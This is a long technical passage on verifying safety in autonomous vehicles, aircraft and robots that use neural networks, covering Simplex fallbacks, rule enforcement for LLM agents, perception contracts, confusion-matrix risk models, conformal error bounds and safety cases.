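Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) as their main example of a Simplex design. The main controller is the pilot, and the design relies on no assumptions about the pilot, not even that they are awake. The fallback is a single manoeuvre: roll level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The switch continuously predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre if that path would meet the terrain on a stored map, plus a buffer.

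The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. This order proved critical to the pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their responses, the designers decided that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if less than 1.5 s remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

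The system doesn't act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters, reports that tests up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the formula for failure-free driving, that would rule out a failure rate above 0.18% with 95% confidence, if the test recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

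The Air Force counted these rescues itself, and calculating a success rate would also require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent. The rescues are still rare evidence from real emergencies. The system remains in use, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows a technician servicing its components in March 2026.

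The F-16 is also a favourable case because mountains don't move, and the aircraft gets its position from navigation instruments and the height of the ground from a map. An unexpected obstacle in front of a car may move and isn't on a map.

### Rules for agents

Language models now control some robots and vehicles, and their actions are too varied for a single braking formula. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write individual rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as blocking the action or asking a person. For a household robot, an order to start the microwave might trigger a rule that checks for metal inside and blocks the order if there is any.

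In tests, the rules prevented all hazardous actions by simulated household robots and over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code. Self-driving cars using the rules obeyed all the traffic laws tested. Checking the rules took only milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules for the robots, 96% of the warnings were justified, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. The driving rules o1 wrote prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

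The perfect scores came from rules that people wrote for known hazards, so they are better evidence that enforcement works than that the rules are complete. Such a list of rules is also weaker than an invariant, because blocking one action doesn't prove that a safe one is left. For example, if a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop, a rule against crossing a solid line may leave it no way to avoid a collision.

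### What if stopping is not safe?

The car's proof ends with the car standing still, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Its fallback might be to circle in a clear area, though it will eventually run out of fuel. A spacecraft's fallback might be to enter a safe orbit. Even a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway is safe only from the obstacle in front of it.

In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont and colleagues describe two kinds of fallback for cars: a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which protects people but may abandon the journey, and handing control to a human. They suggest a fallback may break a minor rule to keep an important one, for example by parking where parking is forbidden.

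A fallback can also cause trouble by interacting with the rest of the vehicle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving vehicle with a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle left its planned path and came too close to an obstacle. Another component limited how quickly the wheels could be steered at low speed, to protect the steering. On a sharp turn towards a concrete barrier, the vehicle couldn't steer quickly enough to follow its path, so the safety system braked. Slowing down tightened the steering limit, and the vehicle strayed further. It could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component worked as intended, and the fault lay in the choice of parameters.

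Two fallbacks may also conflict. An aircraft that has to avoid both the ground and another aircraft can't always use the standard manoeuvre for each. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that choose one manoeuvre for both dangers. These perform better but cost much more to develop than systems that deal with the most urgent danger first, which may, for example, enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

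### Switching back and forth

After the fallback intervenes, the switch needs a rule for when to return control. If it returns control as soon as the state is safe, the main controller may take the system straight back to the limit. For example, if a network always closes the gap to the car ahead, the fallback will brake, the network will accelerate, and the fallback will brake again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this cycle can wear out components and make the ride unpleasant.

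The switch can instead keep the fallback in control until a stricter condition is met. For example, it might start braking at the limit but return control only when the gap is 10 m larger. This reduces switching, but the car spends more time under a controller that can only brake. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which combines a learned controller with a traditional one for following a path, acknowledges that the safe controller may perform worse.

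Barrier functions should reduce chattering because they change the command smoothly. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters too, so engineers probably can't prevent it through the choice of method alone.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a switch and a fallback when a simple controller can do the job, because the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail. The original car is such a case, since its controller was already a single line of arithmetic. Adding a second line as a fallback would not have prevented the collision.

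### When the model is wrong

The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². If the fallback starts at 31 m on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Engineers can instead prove the invariant for a range of braking values. If braking ranges from 7 to 8 m/s², the required gap at 20 m/s rises to 34.6 m. Covering the wet road as well requires a gap of 56 m, so on a dry road the car would brake 25 m earlier than necessary. A road sensor could reduce this extra distance, but the proof would then depend on the sensor.

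A proven fallback still needs a working computer to run on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switch run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the main controller, all three fail when that operating system crashes. Simplex protects against a bad command from the neural network, but not against a fault that stops the brake command from being sent.

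### The fallback needs to know where the obstacle is

The proof used the true gap. If the camera network overestimates the gap by 5 m, the switch will accept an estimate of 34 m when the true gap is 29 m. The fallback, though still correct, will then start too late for the car to stop in time.

If engineers know that the network never overestimates the gap by more than 5 m, they can repair the proof by adding 5 m to every threshold. The minimum estimated gap then rises from 31 m to 36 m, as with the 5 m buffer in the falsification example, and the switch intervenes at 38.9 m instead of 33.9 m.

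The repair works only if the error is no more than 5 m. With an error of 6 m, a car that starts braking at an estimate of 36 m has a true gap of 30 m and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the network doesn't detect the obstacle, there is no estimate to correct. The shields for learners with incomplete observations have the same problem, because they need a model of how observations relate to true states. For the car, that model would have to include which true gaps could produce each camera image.

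A proven fallback can therefore make up for an unproven network that chooses the commands, because the proof allows for every command. It can make up for an unproven network that measures the gap only if something outside the Simplex design supplies a bound on the network's error.

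## Can a proof about the whole system treat the network as a contract?

If the controller brakes at an estimated gap of 36 m, the car stops in time as long as the camera network never overestimates the gap by more than 5 m. This suggests a way to prove the whole car safe without analysing the network's weights. Assume–guarantee reasoning divides the argument into two premises:

1. If the network never overestimates the gap by more than 5 m, the car stops before the obstacle.
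2. The network never overestimates the gap by more than 5 m.

Together, the premises imply that the car stops in time. The second premise is a contract for the camera and network. It requires the error to stay within the bound under certain assumed conditions, such as daylight and a clean lens. The contract is stated in terms of the estimated gap and the true one, so nobody has to define an obstacle in pixels.

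Engineers can prove the premise about the car with a few lines of arithmetic, but the premise about the network is much harder to prove. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tools for verifying networks can't prove it. Those tools relate a network's output to its input image, while the contract relates the output to the true distance, which isn't part of the image. Researchers therefore look for a substitute, such as a run-time check, a table of measured error rates or a statistical bound.

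### How wrong can the network safely be?

A limit of 5 m at all times is stricter than the car needs. At 20 m/s, the car is safe if the network gives one estimate of 36 m or less before the true gap falls below 31 m, and the controller keeps braking once it has started. An estimate of 300 m does no harm when the true gap is 80 m. The weakest assumption is the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees the car is safe.

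*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* derives such a condition automatically for TaxiNet, the network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

The analysis divides the position into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller can steer left, steer right or go straight. A program then finds the assumption in three steps:

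1. Combine the models of the controller and aircraft, and let the estimate take any of the nine values at any time, however wrong.
2. Find every sequence of estimates that could take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.
3. Remove those sequences. The ones that remain form the weakest assumption.

The result tolerates many errors, because each command follows from three different estimates:

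| True position and heading | Safe commands | Safe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All three | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, heading left | Straight or right | 6 of 9 |
| Right of the line, straight | Straight or left | 6 of 9 |
| Right of the line, heading right | Left only | 3 of 9 |

In the last row, the network may output "centre, heading right" or "right, straight" instead of the truth, since the controller steers left in all three cases. Engineers can use each row to test the network on labelled images. This test is more lenient than requiring the correct answer, because it allows errors that don't affect safety.

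The model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, while the assumption has 7 and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. With 101 position intervals instead of three, the network has 303 possible outputs, the model has 92,709 states, and the assumption has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute. The size of the network doesn't affect any of these figures, because the analysis doesn't use the network's internals.

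#### Using the assumption as a monitor

A monitor can check the assumption during operation and put the aircraft into a safe state if the estimates violate it. The monitor receives only the estimates, all of which could be wrong, but the aircraft starts from a known position, and in the model each command moves it to a known next position. The monitor can therefore, in effect, compute where the aircraft must be from the commands so far and reject any estimate that would lead to a dangerous command. Its seven states correspond to the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach.

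The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. Wind or a slippery surface could move a real aircraft away from the position the monitor calculated.

The monitor can also make the aircraft hard to use. *Assumption Generation* reports that the chance of at least one violation approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, although this chance grows much more slowly for a more accurate network. The aircraft stays safe in the model, but the monitor will almost certainly interrupt it on a long enough journey.

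### Replacing the network with a table of its mistakes

The weakest assumption allows for a network that is wrong in the worst possible way. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, instead measured how often TaxiNet is wrong. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, a table that compares true and estimated values. This is their matrix for the heading, converted to percentages:

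| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar matrix covers five positions, from far left to far right. The two matrices replace the camera and network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. At each step, the model draws an estimate using the measured probabilities, the controller picks a command, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead to a failure.

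The matrices show where the danger lies. Suppose the aircraft is centred and straight. TaxiNet often mistakes "straight" for "left", so there is a 26.6% chance that the controller steers right. The aircraft is then right of the line and heading right, where only steering left is safe, but there is a 19.9% chance that the controller goes straight. If it does, the aircraft reaches the far right, and there is a 17.2% chance that it goes straight again and leaves the taxiway:

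0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.9%

The corresponding path on the left has a probability of less than 0.01%, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading far more reliably. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. Developers could train the network on more images of aircraft heading right.

#### Adding a guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Its rules check the values of units inside the network. One rule matched 755 of 5,554 test images, and the network's estimates were off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees on all of them. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row.

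The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%). On these, the network identified the position correctly 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4%, and the heading 76.0% of the time, up from 70.0%. The next table follows the published model through the first three commands, using figures calculated from the matrices.

| Failure within three commands | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
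| Turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A modest gain in accuracy roughly halves the risk, because a failure usually takes several errors. Each command in this simple model moves the aircraft by a whole zone, so the percentages don't predict how a real aircraft would behave.

The measured probabilities are uncertain. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left produced the estimate "right", but by the formula for failure-free driving, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. A second tool therefore computes a confidence interval for the failure probability. It couldn't analyze more than three commands within two hours, even after Păsăreanu and colleagues left out the errors they had never observed. The ordinary model checker handled 29 commands in under 0.1 seconds.

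### Errors that last for several frames

The Markov chain draws an independent estimate at every step, but real camera errors often persist from one frame to the next because the fog or reflection that caused them is still there.

If the guard has an independent 17.9% chance of rejecting each image, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 1 in 30 million. If instead a rejection is followed by another 80% of the time, the probability is 0.179 × 0.8⁹, or 2.4%. The very low probability of giving up in the model is therefore weak evidence about how often a real aircraft would have to stop.

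The same applies to the car. Suppose 5% of frames overestimate the gap by more than 5 m and the rest are exact. At ten frames a second, the car receives at least two frames as the true gap shrinks from 36 m to 31 m. It brakes in time if any of them is exact.

| Bad frames in a row | If errors are independent | If an error repeats with probability 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 3.2% |
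| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 0.67% |

With lasting errors, the chance of two bad frames is 16 times higher. A faster camera would also help much less than you would expect from the middle column, because the extra frames would mostly contain the same error.

A confusion matrix can't distinguish the two cases, because it counts images without regard to their order. Engineers could extend the model to track whether the last estimate was wrong, and measure how often errors repeat in recordings of whole drives. The model would then need more data, particularly on rare errors.

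### Perception contracts

Hsieh, Mitra and others developed a method that lets the permitted error depend on the situation. A perception contract lists, for each true state, the estimates that the network may give. For the car at 20 m/s, it has to ensure that the car brakes in time. Suppose engineers also want to prevent needless braking when the obstacle is more than 60 m away. The contract could then be:

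| True gap | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|
| More than 60 m | More than 36 m |
| 33 to 60 m | Anything |
| 31 to 33 m | 36 m or less |

The car travels 2 m between frames, so one frame always falls in the last row and triggers the brakes if they aren't already on. At a true gap of 100 m, the network may report 40 m or 400 m. A single error bound for all distances would have to be about as strict as the last row's, and the network would probably exceed it often at long range, where distances are hard to judge.

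For a more complicated vehicle, engineers fit the contract by computer. Mitra and colleagues describe two requirements that it has to meet:

- **Correctness:** the rest of the system is safe whenever the estimates stay within the contract. Engineers prove this with the same tools that they use for systems without neural networks.
- **Conformance:** the network's actual estimates stay within the contract. Engineers check this against recorded or simulated data in which the true state is known.

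A tighter contract makes it easier to prove the system safe, but the network will break it more often. The fitting program therefore considers only contracts that pass the safety proof and chooses the one that agrees with the most data. The contract can be a set of formulas, a decision tree or a small neural network.

If no contract works in all conditions, engineers can narrow the operational design domain. They start with a wide range of conditions, try to fit a contract, and shrink the range until a contract passes both checks. Researchers used this process to find the lighting and sun angles in which a vision-based landing system is safe.

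The evidence is weakest for conformance. A network that kept the contract on every recorded image might still break it on the next one. *Assumption Generation* makes this criticism of earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues, and describes their result as an empirical measure of how close a network comes to its contract.

A contract is also difficult to check on the road, because the table above starts from the true gap, which the car doesn't know. The car can use the table in reverse, but an estimate of 40 m rules out only the last row, so the true gap is at least 33 m if the estimate satisfies the contract. The car can act on that worst case, but it can't tell whether the estimate does satisfy the contract.

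### Putting a probability on the error

Conformal prediction, which some monitors use to bound forecasting errors, can also bound the network's errors. Suppose engineers drive towards obstacles 999 times, measure the network's error once in each run, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next run is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 990th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 990/1,000, or 99%. In general, the bound for coverage 1 − α from N errors is the one in position

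(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This works for any network, whatever the shape of its error distribution. But it covers only one step, and a ten-second approach contains 100 frames.

The simplest way to extend the guarantee is a union bound, which limits the probability of at least one failure to the sum of the individual probabilities. If each of 100 frames has a 1% chance of failure, the sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. For 99% coverage over the whole run, each frame may have only a 0.01% chance of failure, which means 99.99% coverage. The required position, (N + 1) × 0.9999, is no greater than N only if N is at least 9,999, so engineers would need at least 9,999 runs. With exactly that many, each frame's bound would be the largest error recorded for that frame, so one freak result would determine it.

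#### Bounds for whole runs

Engineers can instead treat each run as one data point by recording only its largest error. With 999 runs, they can use the 990th smallest of these errors as a bound, and the probability that every frame of a new run stays within it is at least 99%. If the bound is below 5 m, the car stops in time in at least 99% of runs. For the same probability, 99 runs are enough, but the bound is then the largest error in any of them.

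This also handles errors that last for several frames. A reflection that spoils ten frames in a row affects only one run, and the method assumes nothing about how frames within a run are related. But the largest error in a run sets the bound for the whole run. If the network is often 20 m wrong at long range, the proof has to allow for a 20 m error close to the obstacle too.

#### Bounds that depend on the state

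Setting a different bound for each time step can reduce this caution. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, argue that errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. They divide the possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each from the largest error of each run within that region.

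The regions share the permitted chance of failure. For 95% coverage with two regions, the error in each could have a 2.5% chance of exceeding its bound. A search program chooses the region boundaries to keep the error bounds small, especially in regions that the vehicle visits often and early in the run. A second program calculates every state the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the bounds. The vehicle stays within this set with a probability of at least 95%.

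Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles, with 4,000 runs of each. The first is an underpowered car that must swing back and forth between two hills to climb one of them, using a network that estimates its position from camera images. The second is a model racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table compares the size of the smallest set calculated by each method, measured as the total range of possible states for the hill car and the total area of possible positions for the racing car.

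| | Hill car, by state | Hill car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the calculated set | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Closest the set comes to a wall | | | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For the hill car, the set is 21% smaller, but the calculation took five times as long and needed seven regions. With only two regions, the set was much larger than the one from time-based bounds. For the racing car, the set is only half a per cent smaller, but the method covered more of the test runs and showed that the car stays slightly further from the wall.

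The network had learned from clear images, so Geng and colleagues blurred the hill car's images to imitate a change in conditions. The calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the bounds hold for a network in conditions it wasn't trained for, but not that they still hold if conditions change after calibration.

### Shields for uncertain states

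An ordinary shield requires the true state as input. Conformal shielding, a proposal from 2025, instead uses a set of states that contains the true one with a stated probability, and permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network estimates a gap of 37 m. A larger error bound leaves fewer actions:

| Error bound | Smallest possible gap | Permitted for the next 0.1 s |
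|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 34 m | Accelerate, hold speed or brake |
| 4 m | 33 m | Hold speed or brake |
| 5 m | 32 m | Brake |

Braking is always the cautious choice for this car, but some systems have no such action. If the set for the taxiing aircraft contains both "left, heading left" and "right, heading right", the aircraft must steer right in the first state and left in the second. No command is safe in both, so the shield has to hand control to something else, such as a pilot.

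The probability applies to each decision separately. If each set has 99% coverage, the union bound again gives no guarantee over 100 decisions. The shield would need sets that cover the whole run, which are larger and permit fewer actions.

### When conditions change

All the measurements come from particular conditions. If a manufacturer calibrates the car in summer and sells it in a snowy country, the methods fail in different ways:

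| Method | What happens if the images change |
|---|---|
| Weakest assumption as a monitor | The aircraft stays safe in the model, but the monitor may interrupt it more often |
| Confusion matrix | The calculated failure probability no longer applies |
| Perception contract | The safety proof still holds, but the network may break the contract more often |
| Conformal bound | The guaranteed coverage no longer applies |

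The monitor is the most resistant because it does not depend on the network's accuracy. It would still fail if snow changed how the aircraft responds to steering.

In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu is asked what happens if the data are unrepresentative, and she answers that a system should be safe "at least in this average case". That is a reasonable minimum, since a system that fails even there needs more work. She suggests adding a detector to guard against unfamiliar inputs, but it will miss some errors because the network can also make wrong estimates from familiar images.

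In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure whether an old model still fits new conditions. They replace each probability in the confusion matrix with a confidence interval and calculate the highest failure probability that the intervals allow. For example, TaxiNet recognised a right heading in 51.6% of 1,972 images, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 54%. In a new environment, engineers collect runs in which the true state is known and estimate how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old intervals. If TaxiNet now recognises only 45% of right headings, the old safety result probably doesn't apply.

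This calculation gives a separate confidence for each state. Using the lowest is cautious, but a state with very little new data can make that figure uselessly low. Peper and colleagues recommend the median, which distinguished old conditions from new ones well. The median is a weak safety measure, though, because it can stay high even if the model is wrong about almost half the states. Those may well include dangerous states, because a vehicle that usually drives safely rarely visits them. The method also needs labelled data from the new environment, so it can't give a warning when a car drives into snow for the first time.

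### What a statistical premise can prove

Even if the proof about the car is correct, its conclusion is no more certain than its premise about the network. If the network stays within 5 m in 99% of runs, the proof shows that the car stops in time in at least 99% of runs. The car may also stop in time in some of the remaining 1%, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The 99% is an average over all runs, like the coverage of a predictive monitor, so the network could exceed the bound on every approach into a low sun if those approaches make up only 1% of runs.

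When failures are rare, a proof that relies on a conformal bound still needs an enormous amount of data, as direct testing does. A conformal guarantee that at most one run in 100 million exceeds the bound requires at least 99,999,999 calibration runs. Direct testing needs about 300 million collision-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below one in 100 million.

At lower levels of safety, direct testing can even support a stronger claim than the conformal proof. If none of the 4,000 simulated runs of the racing car had hit a wall, the formula for failure-free driving would put the collision rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. The conformal proof uses the same number of runs but shows only that the car stays within the calculated set, and therefore avoids the walls, at least 95% of the time.

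The proof covers every pattern of errors within the bounds, including patterns that never occurred in the recordings. Engineers can also use it to work out how accurate the network has to be, which helps them decide whether to improve the network, brake earlier or add a sensor. If they fit stronger brakes, they can recalculate the stopping distance without analysing the network again. They may still need new calibration runs, because a car that brakes differently approaches obstacles differently, so its camera records different images.

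## How do tests, monitors and proofs combine into a case for safety?

The proof that the car stops relies on an assumption about the camera network that only measurements can support. Whoever decides to release the car therefore has to weigh proofs, test results and monitors together. Engineers do this in a safety case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. They start from the safety requirements for the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for that component.

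According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), manufacturers could make their case for driver assistance by gathering the documents that standards call for. For an automated car, they also have to explain how each piece of evidence contributes to safety, both before release and afterwards. That explanation will come under scrutiny again if an accident leads to a liability case.

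Safety cases often consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a newer framework, Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. Engineers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

### A short case for the braking car

Suppose the controller applies full braking when the estimated gap falls to 36 m, so the car can still stop in time if the estimate is up to 5 m too high. A monitor compares the change in the estimated gap with the wheel speed and triggers full braking if the two disagree. The engineers want to show that, on dry roads in daylight, the car hits a stationary obstacle in at most 6.5 of every 100,000 approaches at 20 m/s.

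| Claim | Support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if it receives the order to brake at a true gap of 31 m or more | Proof from the laws of motion | Brakes that deliver less than 8 m/s² or take longer than 0.3 s to act |
| The controller orders full braking whenever the estimate is 36 m or less | Proof about the program | A computer crash or a lost message to the brakes |
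| The network overestimates the gap by more than 5 m in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches | Test statistics: about 3,000 approaches without such an error | Test approaches that differ from those in service |
| The monitor fails to order braking in time for at most 6.5% of these errors | Test statistics: 2 of 31 simulated errors missed | Errors in service that differ from the simulated ones |
| The car drives itself only on dry roads in daylight | Monitoring with light and road sensors | A patch of ice that the road sensor doesn't recognise |
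| The obstacle does not move | Hazard analysis and expert review | A parked lorry that rolls towards the car |

If the other claims hold, the car can hit the obstacle only when the network makes a large error and the monitor misses it. The chance of this is 1/1,000 × 6.5%, or 6.5 in 100,000.

The proofs' conclusions are certain as long as their assumptions hold, so the proofs add no percentage of their own. The doubt is whether the brakes, the computer and the road behave as assumed. Monitors can check some of these assumptions. For example, the car could measure its deceleration whenever it brakes hard on a dry road, and warn the owner if the brakes no longer reach 8 m/s². *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes this combination of proofs and monitors for a simulated Mars rover. The researchers proved properties of the rover's software in Dafny, a programming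 language with a built-in verifier. The proof relied on a constraint on the software's inputs from its environment, and a monitor checked that constraint during the simulation.

Test results also have a confidence level. If the engineers have 95% confidence in the network's error rate and 95% in the monitor's miss rate, their confidence that both figures hold may be only 90%, because the two 5% chances of being wrong can add up. To keep 95% overall, they could require 97.5% for each figure. The network would then need about 3,700 approaches without a large error instead of 3,000.

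A real safety case would be far longer than six rows. One published example is for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. Its developers say it has a complete safety case, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists SMIRK among earlier work.

### When can engineers multiply failure rates?

The calculation above is correct only if the monitor misses 6.5% of the errors the network makes in service. That rate comes from 2 misses in 31 errors, the same numbers as in Yang and Wang's simulated test of a pedestrian monitor, whose hard scenarios included fog and glare. Engineers choose such conditions because they produce many errors quickly, but the rare errors of ordinary driving may be of a different kind.

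The car's monitor detects sudden jumps in the estimate but not a constant overestimate. Suppose the two errors it missed in simulation were both constant overestimates. If half of the errors in service are constant overestimates, the monitor misses 50% of all errors, and the car hits the obstacle in 50 of every 100,000 approaches. This happens because the mix of errors has changed, even though neither the network nor the monitor has become worse.

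| Share of the network's errors in service that the monitor misses | Collisions per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|
| 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 21% | 21 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

The 21% is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for 2 misses in 31. So even if the simulated errors were perfectly representative, the test would not rule out a collision rate three times higher than the one in the safety case.

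A monitor's overall accuracy is no substitute for its miss rate. If the network fails in one approach out of 1,000, a monitor that never gives a warning is 99.9% accurate but misses every error.

Measuring the miss rate on errors from real driving takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 6.5% of errors, engineers need 45 errors, all of which it catches. At one error per 1,000 approaches, this takes about 45,000 approaches. Testing the complete car for a collision rate of at most 6.5 in 100,000 would take about 46,000 approaches without a collision. Measuring the error rate and the miss rate separately therefore saves hardly any driving unless engineers provoke errors artificially, and then they need a good reason to believe that those errors resemble the real ones. Without such a reason, the cautious choice is to assume that the monitor misses every error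 and to claim a collision rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

### A robot that grasps space debris

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis et al., 2022) combines proofs and monitors for a real robot. A spacecraft has to grip a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it closer. The spacecraft's camera produces a 3D point cloud. The software, which doesn't use a neural network, removes the background, divides the nozzle's surface into smooth patches, and chooses the best place to grip.

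The usual advice is to write formal requirements before the software. In this project, as *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) points out, the system was almost complete when verification began. The team started with two requirements: the spacecraft must grasp the motor at the best point and draw it closer, and it must not collide with it. They broke these down into more detailed ones and wrote all 20 in FRET, NASA's restricted English for requirements. They then used different methods for different requirements:

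- **Proof.** They used Dafny for five requirements on the image processing and the choice of grip. For example, the filtered cloud must contain at least one point, and the software must report an error if it finds no possible grip.
- **Monitoring.** They checked eight requirements with ROSMonitoring, a tool that generates monitors for robots that run on the widely used Robot Operating System. These covered matters such as grip force, pulling distance and whether the gripper closed near the chosen point.
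- **Neither.** They met two requirements through the set-up, by placing the camera 0.5 m from the motor and keeping the motor still. They checked the path of the arm by watching it.

The proof and the monitors also supported each other. The Dafny proof assumes that the camera delivers at least one point, and a monitor checked this assumption in the recorded data.

Dafny verified every property the team asked for, but in a hand-written model, not in the Python program that controls the robot. The model simplifies the Python library functions and uses exact real numbers. The team also added a step that returns the unfiltered point cloud if the filter would remove every point, which let them prove that the result is never empty. The proof applies to the robot only if the Python program behaves the same way. Even then, an unfiltered cloud may be a poor basis for choosing a grip.

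The monitors read log files after each run, so they could not have stopped the arm. To test them, the team reduced the grip force to 40 N. The motor slipped out of the fingers during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation. This shows that the two monitors work, but the team injected only one fault, and it directly broke a monitored requirement. The test therefore gives no estimate of how many unexpected faults the monitors would catch.

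The physical robot revealed mistakes in the requirements themselves. In simulation, the robot met all the monitored requirements, but on the hardware it violated two:

| Requirement | Original value | What happened on the hardware | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling distance | 0.3 to 0.5 m | The arm's safety mode limited it to a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Grip force | 180 N | 180 N was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 N |

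Engineers can reasonably change a requirement that turns out to be wrong, but the safety case has to explain why the weaker version is still safe. Otherwise, they could make any failed test pass by moving the limit. Farrell and colleagues based the new force range on experiments with their equipment. A heavier piece of debris might need more than 100 N, which would defeat the claim that the grip holds.

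### How far has research got?

Most published work uses a single formal method. Of the 181 papers on autonomous robots in the survey by Azaiez and colleagues, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification (checking a specification during operation) and 18 used theorem proving. Only 31 papers, or 17%, combined different formal approaches, compared with 13% in an earlier survey. Papers covering a learned component were still rare, peaking at six in 2024.

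These counts are a rough guide. The researchers searched for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, so they may have missed papers that use other methods. They also warn that their search differed too much from the earlier one for a simple comparison. A paper that combines a proof with test statistics would not count as a combination, because testing isn't a formal method.

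How to combine evidence from tests, monitors and proofs is still an open question. In June 2026 Farrell and colleagues published the conclusions of a 2024 workshop with 30 participants. They ask whether results from different techniques deserve different levels of confidence, whether one number could express the overall confidence, and how to combine all the results into a single defensible argument. They also ask how engineers can be sure that different techniques verify the same property.

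That last question matters even for the braking car. Suppose the proof uses the gap measured from the front bumper, but the test team's laser rangefinder is mounted 1 m behind the bumper. The team therefore records every true gap as 1 m too long, and an overestimate of 6 m appears to be only 5 m. The proof and the test report both seem to support the 5 m limit, but the real error can be 6 m, which is enough to cause a collision.

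Comparing the results of several techniques on the same task is one way to find such mismatches. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that must check that a person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right before handing them a table leg. Researchers applied formal verification, simulation and physical experiments to this handover and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others. This improves the evidence, but it doesn't produce a combined probability of failure.

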